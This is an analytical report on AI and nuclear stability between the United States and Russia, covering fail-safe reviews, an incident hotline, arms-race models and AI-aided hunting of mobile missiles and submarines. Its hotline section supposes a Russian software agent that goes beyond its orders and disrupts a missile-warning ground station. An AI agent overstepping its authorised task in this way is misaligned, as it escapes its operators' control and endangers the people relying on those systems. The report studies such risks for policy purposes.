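In a fail-safe review, a government checks its own protections against a mistaken, accidental or unauthorised launch. Five organisations called for such reviews in the European Leadership Network's *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026). They stressed that stronger national safeguards need no negotiation, treaty or verification. Su and colleagues cite an American review in 2022 as an example and say future reviews should cover technical failures in AI models. A report on AI and nuclear risk by CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, also recommended that reviews of the American arsenal consider AI.

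Nikita Gryazin writes in the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) that reviewers should check whether anyone could corrupt an AI system's input data or its results, whether it is clear who is responsible, and whether people can still interrupt an automated process. He wants governments to repeat the reviews as the technology changes.

The signatories of the February statement include a former chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff and a former head of India's strategic forces, but the only one listed under Russia is an independent researcher. Still, each country can carry out this review without the other. An American review would make an American mistake less likely even if Russia did nothing, although it could not protect the United States from a Russian mistake.

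### A channel for incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for messages about incidents involving "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for very advanced AI. Lonergan (2026) argues in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the channel is a confidence-building measure, an agreed practice that lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting weapons. The channel has no means of verification or enforcement.

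Washington and Moscow could add a similar procedure to their existing hotlines. Each would name an office staffed around the clock, and the two would agree on what a message should contain and how quickly the other side should answer. Chatham House suggested that Washington and Beijing include AI-caused emergencies in their crisis procedures and exercises. Zhou wants the United States, Russia and China to use a hotline to prevent false nuclear alarms caused by AI and to warn one another when satellites come dangerously close.

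### An incident from alarm to reply

Suppose Russian military intelligence sends a software agent, a program that plans and carries out its own steps, into computer networks that help Ukraine. One network belongs to a ground station that receives data from an American warning satellite. The dual-use satellite watches for nuclear launches and also detects the shorter-range missiles that Russia fires at Ukrainian cities. The agent's operators want it to copy files, but it gets into the station's control system instead, and the computers begin to restart.

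At 14:05 American officers stop receiving the satellite's data. Their other satellites and ground radars show no launch, but a radar cannot detect a distant missile until it has climbed above the horizon. If more satellites failed, the president would have less time to respond to an attack. Technicians then find commands in the station's computers that no staff member entered. The cause could be a spy, a criminal, a faulty program or the first step in a nuclear attack. Gryazin warns that AI and cyber operations make such explanations harder to tell apart.

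Strategic Command sends some bomber crews to their aircraft as a precaution. Russian officers notice but know nothing about the agent, so they have no innocent explanation for the move.

At 14:20 the American duty office sends a message reporting that unauthorised commands, apparently automated, have interrupted a missile-warning system. The office says the United States has detected no launch, has taken precautions and is not preparing to attack. It asks Russia to stop any activity that could be responsible and to reply within 30 minutes. It does not name the satellite or say how much warning coverage remains, because a real attacker would want to know both.

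The Russian duty officer has probably never heard of the agent either. The officer acknowledges the message at once and, under a procedure agreed in advance, asks the intelligence services to pause all automated operations against foreign military networks. The services do not have to work out first which operation caused the trouble. At 14:45 Moscow replies that automated activity ended at 14:40, that nobody had ordered an attack on missile warning, and that Russian nuclear forces remain at their normal readiness. This wording lets Russia help without admitting in writing that it was spying.

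The reply gives American officers a reason to wait and some specific claims to check. The restarts should have stopped at 14:40, and the remaining American sensors should show no unusual movement of Russian missiles. But the officers cannot confirm that the agent went beyond its orders, and a government planning a real attack could send the same reply. Strategic Command would therefore probably keep its crews ready until the satellite data had returned and stayed normal for some time.

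The channel could also make the crisis worse. If the Russian officer could not find the right agency within 30 minutes, the Americans might treat the silence as a sign of guilt. Gryazin recommends testing hotlines regularly, which would help the two offices set a realistic deadline.

### Objections and replies

Critics of a human-control pledge say it asks governments to give up something they never wanted. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a former White House official recalled suggesting in mid-2021 that the United States promise not to use AI for nuclear decisions. Pentagon officials found the idea odd and wondered why anyone would do that. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that leaders will not hand nuclear use to a machine because it will always depend on political and military decisions.

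Leaders also tend to choose the easiest step available. The easiest of Zhou's suggestions was to repeat a 2022 statement that nobody can win a nuclear war, and the three leaders did so in Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *Trump, Putin and Xi Commit to Nuclear-Risk Dialogue in Shenzhen* (2026).

One reply is that governments may come to find automation attractive. The commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". He left open what Russia might do when the technology improves. A ban is easier to agree on before anyone wants what it covers. Chatham House also values the Biden–Xi statement as proof that rival powers could agree on the subject at all. Washington and Beijing agreed on an incident channel less than two years later, though the statement may have had little to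 do with it.

Other critics fear that talks about AI will replace talks about weapons. In 2023, some officials from countries without nuclear weapons opposed a sentence on human control in an American-led declaration on military AI. According to Su and colleagues, the officials worried that it might make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate, and Washington left the sentence out. Kimball fears that talks among all five NPT nuclear powers could replace direct negotiations between Washington and Moscow, which he thinks might produce results sooner.

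Gryazin answers that reducing risks makes the world safer while disarmament talks are blocked, and does not replace them. This is persuasive for now, because the United States and Russia have no negotiations on warheads that AI talks could displace. It would be less persuasive if such negotiations became possible and leaders preferred to announce another pledge. Moscow may have a different objection, because settling the easy subjects separately would leave Ryabkov with less to trade for limits on missile defence.

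The most serious criticism is that the pledge addresses the wrong part of the problem. Ford (2026) observes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* that most people think first of "killer robots" taking over the decision to start a nuclear war, and that Biden and Xi addressed this fear. But a president who makes the final decision could still rely on a decision-support system that has misread the evidence. Kimball warns that people under stress may trust a computer's advice over their own judgement. War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy, adds that AI systems can invent facts and that users often cannot see how the systems reach their conclusions.

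A pledge would allow all of this. The former White House official thinks it should, because AI could greatly improve early warning, and calls the idea of keeping AI out of nuclear command altogether "profoundly wrong". Zhou would limit AI to a supporting role in assessing threats, but many of the critics see the danger in that role.

Supporters of small agreements reply that the pledge is only a beginning. Chatham House wants governments to discuss AI errors and how people work with the software next. Gryazin proposes a minimum standard under which decision-makers would know when AI had produced an assessment, could question its assumptions and stated confidence, and would have the authority and time to disregard it. Labeling AI assessments and training officers to challenge them would be fairly inexpensive. Guaranteeing enough time is much harder while both countries keep missiles ready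 to launch within minutes, so Gryazin also wants them to lower the readiness of their nuclear forces. That would be a much larger concession than anything else on his list, and it would bring the two governments back to negotiating about the weapons themselves.

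## Does one side's build-up cause the other's?

Kimball expects Russia to load more warheads if the United States does, and Ryabkov blames American missile defence for Russia's newest weapons. Both assume that each country builds largely because the other does. If they are right, restraint by one government could slow both build-ups, but a government would gain much less from holding back if each country builds mainly for its own reasons.

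### McNamara and the security dilemma

Strategists call this pattern action-reaction. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary for most of the 1960s, gave the best-known account of it in a speech in San Francisco on 18 September 1967. He said that, whatever the two superpowers intended, any build-up of nuclear forces by one, including missile defences, would "necessarily trigger reactions" by the other. Even a realistic chance of a build-up would be enough. Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014) quotes the passage and notes the awkwardness of McNamara endorsing a limited missile defence, supposedly against China, in the same speech.

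Caution drives each side to build more. Weapons take years to build, so planners have to guess what the enemy will have when their own weapons are ready, and they prefer to guess high. In his speech *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara (1967) said that security meant preparing for a "worst plausible case". The United States then kept more than 2,200 nuclear weapons on alert, although by his own reckoning 400 of them could destroy half of Soviet industry and over a third of the population. In December 1962 he had told President Kennedy that he would take the estimated requirement for strategic forces, double it and buy that. Soviet planners who looked at the American force and made a similar allowance would have wanted a very large force too.

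Two governments can cause each other's build-up even if both want only to be safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the classic explanation that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. Britain needed a big navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also raid any other country's coast and cut off its trade. Jervis also quotes a 1903 memorandum in which a British army officer discussed railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The officer considered what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did and if both did, but not if neither did, and he concluded that Britain should build.

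Jervis thought the security dilemma was milder for a state that could survive a surprise attack. Its leaders can wait to see what a rival does and need not match every weapon. A secure second-strike force should therefore ease the dilemma, and anything that seems to threaten that force should make the dilemma worse.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and Quaker who also pioneered weather forecasting by calculation, had put a similar idea into mathematics before the Second World War. Let x and y be the sizes of two countries' arsenals. Then:

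dx/dt = ay − mx + g

dy/dt = bx − ny + h

The left side of the first equation, dx/dt, is the speed at which the first country's arsenal grows, for instance in weapons per year. On the right, ay is the threat, which makes the first country build faster the more weapons its rival has, and a measures how strongly it reacts to each one. The burden, mx, has a minus sign because weapons cost money to keep, so a country that already has many is less keen to add more. The last term, g, covers everything that does not depend on the size of either arsenal, such as hostility, ambition or fear of a third country. In the second equation, b, n and h have the same meanings for the other country.

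The race settles only if mn, the product of the two sides' burdens, is greater than ab, the product of their reactions. Otherwise each increase provokes another big enough to keep the arsenals growing.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that m is 0.3, a is 0.2 and g is 150 weapons a year for both countries. When each has 1,500 weapons, the rival's arsenal leads it to add 300 a year and hostility leads it to add another 150, but the burden offsets all 450, so both stay at 1,500. If new sensors then make each rival weapon look more dangerous and a rises to 0.25, both arsenals eventually double, even though neither country has become more hostile.

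| Strength of reaction (a) | Where each arsenal settles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 500 |
| 0.2 | 1,500 |
| 0.25 | 3,000 |
| 0.3 | Nowhere; each side keeps adding 150 a year |
| Above 0.3 | Nowhere; growth speeds up |

The change from 1,500 to 3,000 is slow. With these numbers, the two countries would need about 14 years to get halfway.

The same 3,000 weapons could also result from leaving a at 0.2 and doubling g to 300, or from a g of 900 between two countries that ignored each other's arsenals. Seeing two arsenals grow together therefore does not show whether one is causing the other to grow. A more useful test is what happens when one country changes course for reasons of its own. In the original example, if the second country cut its arsenal to 750 and kept it there, the first would gradually come down from 1,500 to 1,000. A country that did not react to its rival would not reduce its arsenal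 in response.

The runaway case is the least realistic part of the model. Albert Wohlstetter, an American nuclear strategist, mocked a 1958 study in which the Soviet Union built at least 50,000 missiles to destroy 4,000 Western launchers, and the West then needed half a million to destroy those. Half a million missiles would have cost more than America's national income. He argued that governments also want roads, schools and tanks, and would stop building missiles long before that point.

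### What happened in the Cold War

Wohlstetter disputed the broader belief that American planners always exaggerated the Soviet threat and then built too much in response. *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (Wohlstetter, 1974) compares 51 long-range forecasts of Soviet missile and bomber numbers, which defence secretaries had given Congress since 1962, with what the Soviet Union actually deployed. The actual number was above the midpoint of the forecast range in 49 cases and above the top in 42. For long-range land missiles, the midpoint averaged only two-thirds of the actual number.

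That is strong evidence against the claim that inflated forecasts drove the American build-up in the 1960s. But his series starts just after the "missile gap", the most famous American overestimate. It also counts only launchers and bombers, so it does not cover fears about accuracy or new technology.

He also denied that a bigger threat has to produce a bigger response. McNamara had decided against a heavy missile defence of American cities because the Soviet Union was building enough missiles to overwhelm it, so in this case the Soviet build-up led the United States to do less. Wohlstetter (1974) added in a second article, *Rivals, but No "Race"*, that two countries can hardly be racing unless both are speeding up. American spending on strategic forces had been falling since about 1961 while the Soviet force grew.

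Paul Warnke, who later ran the American arms control agency, replied that the two countries were "apes on a treadmill", copying each other and getting nowhere. *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* (Warnke 2019), by his grandson, retells his main example. When the Soviet Union moved towards missile defences in the mid-1960s, the United States began its own defences and also put several warheads on each missile to get past the Soviet ones. Moscow then did the same. According to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), American land-based missiles carried about 2,200 warheads by the mid-1970s. The Soviet Union deployed its first missile with multiple independently aimed warheads in 1974 and was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force. Some American intelligence projections had it reaching 14,000 by the mid-1980s. It never came close, but Americans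 increasingly saw the growth as a threat.

Each step in that sequence was a sensible military response to the one before, so the sequence is the best Cold War case for action-reaction. But it concerns particular weapons, while Wohlstetter was mostly discussing totals and budgets.

Critics of McNamara's theory like to quote Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, who told a House committee in 1979 that Soviet spending had not responded to American restraint: "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". Two years later his successor, Caspar Weinberger, used a version of the line to ask the Senate for more money, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. Weinberger added that an American build-up was the best way to get the Soviets to stop. The two claims conflict, because if the Soviets built regardless of what the United States did, an American build-up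 would not have stopped them either.

The continued Soviet build-up that Brown described may have had a domestic cause. A 1995 study for the Pentagon found that Soviet leaders did respond to American advances in technology, but that the quantity of weapons came mainly from a huge defence industry that needed steady production. Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021), in *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, quote this finding against McNamara. It is at least as useful for reconciling his view with Brown's, since the Soviet Union could have copied American multiple warheads out of fear and then built too many to keep its factories busy.

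Les Aspin, then a US congressman, said in 1974 that the real competition in the Pentagon was between the army and the navy, never with the Soviet Union. Wohlstetter agreed that such rivalries mattered but saw no reason why they should always increase spending, because other parts of the government compete for the same money.

Trachtenberg and his co-authors work in a tradition that favours stronger American forces, and they accept that the two countries influenced each other. But they reject the idea that American restraint would have led to Russian restraint, because they found no evidence for it. Franklin Miller, a former Pentagon official, gave them an example. The United States reduced its land-based missiles to one warhead each, and Moscow did not do the same.

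One side's cuts may have prompted the other's in 1991. That September, President George H. W. Bush announced that he was withdrawing most of America's shorter-range nuclear weapons without waiting for a treaty, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. But the Cold War was ending, so both leaders may have been responding to lower hostility as much as to each other.

Statistical studies have not settled whether one side's build-up causes the other's. *Lewis F Richardson*, a blog post from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, reports some evidence that models like Richardson's describe military spending by India and Pakistan well. Such models are harder to test on the United States and the Soviet Union, because Moscow kept its real military budget secret and Western researchers had to work with estimates. Also, two budgets that rise steadily for decades will look connected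 whether or not they are.

### Since the caps ended

New START's expiry removed the limits on both countries at once, and neither has announced that it is putting more warheads on its long-range missiles. They may have had an informal understanding to keep to the limits for a while. Two days after the treaty ended, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a report by the news site Axios in their podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*. Axios had reported that American and Russian envoys in Abu Dhabi agreed to stay within the limits for six months while they talked about a successor. Any such deal would have run out in August. On 5 August the Russian daily Коммерсантъ reported that Russia was still keeping its moratorium.

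The most useful evidence about American deployments comes from Gatilov, Russia's ambassador in Geneva. In July 2026 he said that the United States was not yet talking about a direct increase in warheads, according to Вести.ру, but had confirmed that it was ready to load stored warheads quickly and convert some aircraft back to carrying nuclear weapons. He was accusing the United States of wrecking the treaty, so he would have had good reason to mention a large increase in deployed warheads if Moscow had seen one.

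Russia may not know whether the United States has put more warheads on its submarines. Jeffrey Lewis, one of the podcast's hosts, expected the navy to start adding warheads as submarines returned to port, and said the Russians would not know. Knox estimated that the navy needed about six months to load its submarines fully, so it has had enough time. Russian officials also cannot easily ask. In October Ryabkov said that the two countries had no arms control dialogue beyond occasional meetings on the sidelines of other events, according to RIA Novosti.

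If both countries have stayed near the old limits, this is modest evidence of action-reaction, with each side's restraint encouraging the other's, because Russia has said it will respect the caps for as long as the United States does. It could equally mean that neither has started a build-up yet. Ten months is very little time to judge by, particularly if arsenals adjust as slowly as they do in Richardson's model.

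Governments mostly cite other countries when they explain why they want more freedom. The United States gave up the caps because of China. On 5 December 2026 Lavrov told a conference in Doha that going back to the old agreements would hardly be useful, Коммерсантъ reported. He said Russia had to reassess the situation, including France's plan to extend nuclear deterrence to other European countries and Denmark's interest in it. In Richardson's equations, weapons in third countries come under g and h. They can still start a reaction between the United States and Russia, because any warheads the United States loads in response to China add to the number Russia faces.

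Some individual programmes are more clearly responses to the other side. Russia already has missiles that can reach the United States in half an hour, so a missile as slow as Burevestnik makes sense mainly as a way to get round missile defences, as Putin claims. In 2018 the first Trump administration said it might drop its new sea-launched cruise missile if Russia returned to compliance with its arms control obligations and cut its shorter-range arsenal. This suggests the programme was at least partly a response to Russian weapons.

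Sentinel, Columbia and Sarmat fit the theory less well. They replace ageing weapons, so both countries would probably have built something similar even if the other had built nothing new. The rival's choices could still affect how many each country buys and how many warheads it loads on them.

According to Arms Control Wonk, action-reaction was strongest in the Cold War when missile defences and multiple warheads were maturing, and later when new intermediate-range missiles appeared. The clearest reactions today are again over missile defence and intermediate-range missiles, chiefly the US Golden Dome and Russia's Oreshnik.

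### Is AI competition an arms race?

Most researchers who have compared AI with nuclear weapons do not think that AI as a whole is an arms race, according to a review of 43 such works (Hatz 2025, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*). Their main reason is that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the whole economy, not a type of weapon. They do accept that a wider competition in technology could include an arms race in military AI.

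That distinction is right, but it is hard to apply to large language models, because the Pentagon buys the same models that companies sell to everyone else. Someone in Moscow who sees an American firm build an enormous data centre cannot tell how much of its computing power the armed forces will use.

The American effort is also aimed mainly at China. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes the dominant view in American politics as a wish to keep a general technological lead over China, and much of the work on rivalry that Hatz reviewed is about the United States and China too. Russia gives Washington little reason to hurry, since it has no large models that compete with the best American ones. One study in Hatz's review modelled technology races mathematically and found them particularly dangerous when the competitors are closely matched. The United States and Russia are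 much more closely matched in drones than in large models.

Moscow could still react to an American programme aimed at China. Katzke and Futerman consider an extreme case, an AI so much more capable than people that it could undermine an enemy's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. If Russian or Chinese leaders believed that the United States was about to build one, they might attack its data centres first. The argument depends on such a system bringing a sudden and decisive military advantage, which the paper assumes only to explore the consequences. Gradual improvement would give rivals time to catch up and much less reason to risk a war.

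Unlike missiles, AI can also help a rival, which Richardson's equations do not capture. An American missile in a silo only threatens Russia, but Russian developers can use foreign AI models and chips, as T-Bank and the builders of the V2U drone did. Two countries' AI can therefore advance together because one borrows from the other, even if neither acts out of fear, and a graph of their progress would look just like a race.

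The clearest example of action and reaction in military AI is between Russia and Ukraine. Each army's jamming has pushed the other to find ways for drones to finish an attack without a radio link. These changes take weeks, and each side can see from the wreckage what the other has done. No reaction this direct is visible between Russia and the United States. The Pentagon's plan to buy several hundred thousand cheap drones came after more than three years of the war in Ukraine, but American officers could have learned the value of such drones from Ukraine's use of them as easily as from Russia's.

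### Causing each other, or sharing a cause

It is even harder to show that one country's nuclear build-up drives the other's work on military AI, or the reverse. Good evidence would be a Russian decision to build more mobile launchers because American software had become better at finding them, or an American AI project that began because Russia had added warheads. The public record contains very little evidence of either kind, though secret planning documents might contain more.

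The link from nuclear weapons to AI is better documented. Strategic Command wants software to sort the large volume of data from its sensors, and Golden Dome will have to combine reports from many sensors within minutes. Russian missiles are part of the reason for both needs, but the United States would find such software useful even if Russia had no military AI.

The treaty years provide a rough test of whether warhead numbers drive AI. The Pentagon started Maven in 2017, and military AI grew quickly on both sides over the next eight years, while New START kept deployed warheads roughly level. So military AI did not need a growing nuclear force in order to grow, and a new cap on warheads would probably do little to slow it. Those years are much weaker evidence on whether AI pushes warhead numbers up, because the caps would have held those numbers down anyway. The two governments have been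 free to respond to each other's AI with more deployed warheads only since February 2026.

The war in Ukraine, by contrast, has demonstrably affected both the nuclear and the AI competition. It helped to end the exchange of treaty data in 2023 and led to the sanctions that cut Russia off from advanced chips, and the Russian army learned from it how to use AI in drones. These effects did not depend on AI and nuclear forces influencing each other. In Richardson's terms, the war raised each side's grievances (g and h), and the loss of inspections may also have made each side react more strongly to the other's arms (a and b), since planners who cannot check an arsenal have more reason to fear it.

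A lasting improvement in relations would help distinguish between the two explanations. If hostility is the main cause, both kinds of programme should slow even without a treaty. If American software itself worries Russian planners, they would keep adding launchers and warheads as it improved, even if relations stayed good.

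## Can AI make nuclear forces easier to find and destroy?

American AI could most directly lead Russia to enlarge its arsenal by making its nuclear forces easier to find. If software helped the United States locate more of Russia's hidden missiles, fewer would survive an attack, and Moscow might build extra ones to compensate. Washington would have the same reason to build more if Russia learned to find American submarines.

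AI makes little difference to missiles in silos, because each side already knows where the other's silos are. Silos have become vulnerable because missiles are more accurate. The American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press calculated that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985. By 2017, when they summarised their research in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, the chance was about 90 per cent. AI could matter much more for weapons that survive by hiding, on trucks or at sea.

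### Finding a missile on a truck

Russia's mobile launchers are heavy trucks that can leave their bases in a crisis and move between hiding places. An attacker first has to get a sensor over the right place while a launcher is visible. Ordinary cameras need daylight and clear skies, but radar satellites work at night and through cloud. Next, an analyst or a program has to spot a possible launcher in the image, then identify it as a launcher rather than a timber lorry or a decoy. The attacker must then track the launcher, matching each new sighting to earlier ones well enough to know where it is now. Finally, a weapon has to arrive before the truck drives out of reach.

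AI helps most with detection and identification. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the podcast 80,000 Hours in late 2025 that the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. Developers can train software to recognise mobile launchers from photographs of them on parade, which are easy to find. He thinks such software could greatly reduce the area an attacker has to search. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), Paul Bracken wrote that the United States, China and Russia were already using the search for mobile missiles to practise combining AI with their other targeting systems.

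How well software can track missile trucks in satellite images depends on how often satellites photograph them. Planet, the company whose images revealed China's new silos, operates more than 200 satellites and claims to photograph all the world's land once a day, according to Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program*. That is often enough to notice a silo, which takes months to dig, but a truck averaging 30 kilometres an hour could be 700 kilometres away by the next picture. Military satellites can photograph chosen places more often, and a large fleet of radar satellites would shorten the gaps further.

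Even a perfect sighting goes out of date while a missile is in flight. Suppose a mobile launcher drives off at 30 kilometres an hour in an unknown direction, and one warhead can destroy any launcher within three kilometres. A missile from the American interior takes about half an hour to arrive, by which time the launcher could be anywhere within 15 kilometres of where it was seen. That area is 25 times as large as the area one warhead covers, so the attacker would need at least 25 warheads to be sure of destroying one launcher. If the sighting was already an hour old when the missile left, the number would rise to 225.

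A submarine close to Russia could do much better. Pimpale (2026) notes in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a missile fired on a low, flat path could travel 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. With a fresh sighting, the attacker would then need about three warheads per truck. Rivers, forests and the road network rule out much of each circle, so the attacker would actually need fewer. But driving faster is an easy defence, because doubling a truck's speed quadruples the area the attacker has to cover.

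### Finding a submarine

Seawater blocks radar, so navies search for submarines mainly by sound, but modern missile submarines are very quiet. Stefanick (2025) notes in *Undersea nuclear forces* that a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

Searching a large area requires software to classify faint sounds as submarines or noise thousands or millions of times an hour. More sensitive software misses fewer submarines but raises more false alarms. A program that classified a million sounds an hour and raised one false alarm per million would still produce 24 false alarms a day, and a ship or aircraft might have to investigate each one. AI can reduce both missed submarines and false alarms, but Stefanick found that published systems still perform worse as the submarine's sound gets weaker relative to the background.

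The search itself also depends on luck, because a submarine can move into water the hunter has already checked. If T is the time needed to sweep the whole area once, the chance of having found a randomly moving submarine after time t is:

1 − e^(−t/T)

The chance of finding a submarine is 63 per cent after one full sweep and 95 per cent after three, but it never reaches 100. In Stefanick's example, ten attack submarines hunting for five missile submarines have a 77 per cent chance of finding all five within 180 days, but only about a 10 per cent chance within 60.

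Those results fit a sweep time of 60 days. Shortening that time in the formula gives an estimate of what better technology would do. If AI doubled the speed of the search, the chance of finding all five submarines within 60 days would rise from 10 to 48 per cent. If it made the search ten times as fast, the hunters would have a 77 per cent chance after 18 days instead of 180. Even then, they would have to follow the first submarines they found, undetected, for days or weeks while they looked for the rest.

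Following a submarine is hard too. Listening gives the direction of a sound but not a reliable distance, so the pursuer has to manoeuvre quietly to locate its target. The missile submarine can lead the pursuer past sensors on the seabed, where other ships and aircraft are waiting. Underwater drones could help, but most cannot stay at sea long enough, and they may reveal themselves when they communicate.

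The alternative is to follow each submarine from port. The United States did this to Soviet submarines, and Lieber and Press say that at times it trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. The United States had 96 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 but 50 in 2022, and they would have many other uses in a war. Russian submarines have also become much quieter.

Geography protects Russian and American missile submarines differently. Russia keeps most of its missile submarines in "bastions", defended waters near its own coast such as the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk. Clark and Walton, writing for the Hudson Institute in Washington, report that Russia has filled its Arctic bastion with sensors that could expose American submarines trying to enter. AI may help Russia more than the United States there, because fixed sensors record the same water for years, and those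 recordings are good for training software. American missile submarines instead hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean, which would take about ten times as long to search as a bastion.

### Could satellites see submarines?

A more serious threat to American submarines would have to come from space. Pimpale proposes two kinds of satellite. One would use radar to look for the faint wake a submarine can leave on the surface. The other would shine lasers into the water and measure the reflections, a method he says could detect a submarine down to 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow whatever the satellites found. The United States plans to launch the first of a new group of radar satellites in 2028.

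Eli Sanchez, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), surveyed the same technologies and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. According to the abstract of his talk *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, satellites and lasers would need advances far beyond anything now in sight, and quantum sensors would not solve the problems that limit submarine hunting today. In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) found that only AI that processes sound from passive sonar would improve detection, and only gradually. He considers a threat to missile submarines in the coming decades highly unlikely.

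Sanchez has the better case on radar and lasers. Stefanick also found no evidence that radar can reliably find submarines moving slowly at great depth, as missile submarines normally do on patrol. A laser that needs clear weather would leave large gaps in coverage. Sanchez's forecast about AI and sonar is less well supported because it relies on published algorithms. Navies keep their best work secret, and today's algorithms are a poor guide to what much stronger AI could design in ten years.

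Simulations in *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) suggest that warmer seas will also make submarines harder to find in most of the areas studied, by shortening the distance at which sonar can detect them.

### How many warheads would survive

An example with invented numbers shows how better tracking could lead to a larger arsenal. A country has 150 mobile launchers with four warheads each, 600 in total. An attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying any launcher it finds and cannot hit the others. The average number of surviving warheads is then:

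150 × 4 × (1 − share found × 0.9)

| Share of launchers found | Warheads that survive | Warheads that get through if defences stop half | Launchers needed for 546 warheads to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 546 | 273 | 150 |
| 70% | 222 | 111 | about 369 |
| 95% | 87 | about 44 | about 941 |

If the attacker's share rises from 10 to 70 per cent, the defender loses 324 surviving warheads. To make up this loss by building launchers, it would need about 219 more, carrying 876 warheads, because the attacker would find and destroy most of the new ones too. At 95 per cent, the defender would need more than six times its original force. Uploading would not solve the problem either. At 70 per cent, each of the original 150 launchers would have to carry almost ten warheads, far more than a truck-mounted missile normally does. The attacker would probably buy more weapons to aim at the new launchers,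 an example of the security dilemma.

The example leaves out missiles in silos and on submarines, and it assumes that the defender does not launch before the attack arrives. Russia's real force would therefore be harder to disarm than the table suggests, and even 87 warheads could destroy dozens of American cities.

### Adding missile defence

Missile defence worsens the loss from better tracking. In the example, if the attacker finds 70 per cent of the launchers and its missile defence stops half of the warheads fired in reply, 111 get through instead of 222. For 546 to get through under these conditions, the attacked country would need about 738 launchers, twice as many as it would need if the attacker had no missile defence.

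Assuming that missile defence stops a fixed percentage of warheads understates the danger, because a real defence has a limited number of interceptors. A defence that can stop up to 100 warheads would let 446 through in a retaliatory strike of 546, and 122 through in a strike of 222. But if the attacker has found 95 per cent of the launchers and only 87 warheads survive, the defence could stop all of them. Tracking and defence together could therefore prevent retaliation that neither would prevent alone.

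Pimpale makes the same point more generally, arguing that the better an attacker's missile defence is, the less thorough its first strike has to be. A small version of Golden Dome would therefore worry Russian planners more if they also expected American tracking to improve.

AI might help missile defence directly by distinguishing warheads from the decoys that missiles release in space. But the software would have to learn what Russian decoys look like, and Winter-Levy points out that Russia has a strong incentive to hide them. Russia could also run misleading missile tests so that American developers trained their software on false examples.

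### The case that hiding is getting harder

Lieber and Press based their 2017 argument on long-term improvements in sensors. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. The United States has since gained better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and can send what they detect to commanders much faster. Lieber and Press concluded that governments could no longer assume that mobile missiles would survive, though they did not say the missiles had become easy to find.

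They concluded that if tracking, conventional weapons and missile defence keep improving while a treaty limits only nuclear weapons, cuts leave fewer targets for an attacker to destroy. Most supporters of arms control would reject this conclusion. In the example, halving the force to 75 launchers would leave about 44 surviving warheads when the attacker finds 95 per cent of the launchers. The argument applies more to deep cuts than to a cap at present levels, and it also supports Russia's demand that talks cover missile defence and conventional weapons.

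In 2018 Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published a report on AI and nuclear war that drew on workshops with experts. They thought AI could undermine nuclear stability by 2040. They also warned that a country's beliefs about its enemy's AI could matter as much as the AI's actual abilities.

Pimpale thinks a disarming strike has been out of reach because the satellites, drones and interceptors it requires are too expensive, not because physics forbids it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side building missiles has the advantage. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could do most of the aerospace industry's design and office work and cut costs to about a tenth. If an interceptor cost $100,000 and a rival without such AI still paid $1 million for a missile, the side building interceptors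 would have the advantage.

Pimpale's own figures suggest a smaller saving. At the two rocket companies he examined, research and development accounted for 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration and sales for 21 or 22 per cent. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by roughly half to two-thirds. For costs to fall to a tenth of today's level, AI would also have to make manufacturing and parts much cheaper. Pimpale believes it can, because the price of many parts comes mostly from design and testing. For example, a device that measures which way a satellite is facing can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components. That may be true of electronics, but it is less likely to be true of rocket fuel, metal and launch sites.

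Some forecasts about submarines are bolder. David Stupples of City St George's, University of London, wrote in September 2025 that networks of sensors and AI could make the oceans transparent by the 2030s. *Transparent Oceans?*, an Australian study from 2020, warned that the task of keeping submarines hidden might become "insuperable". Chinese articles have claimed that an AI system could cut an enemy submarine's chance of survival to 5 per cent. According to Asia Times, Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute in London replied that such a system would need several connected layers of sensors and presumably a lot of data on how enemy submarines sound. China would find this data especially hard to get for American missile submarines, which are the quietest and stay far from its coast.

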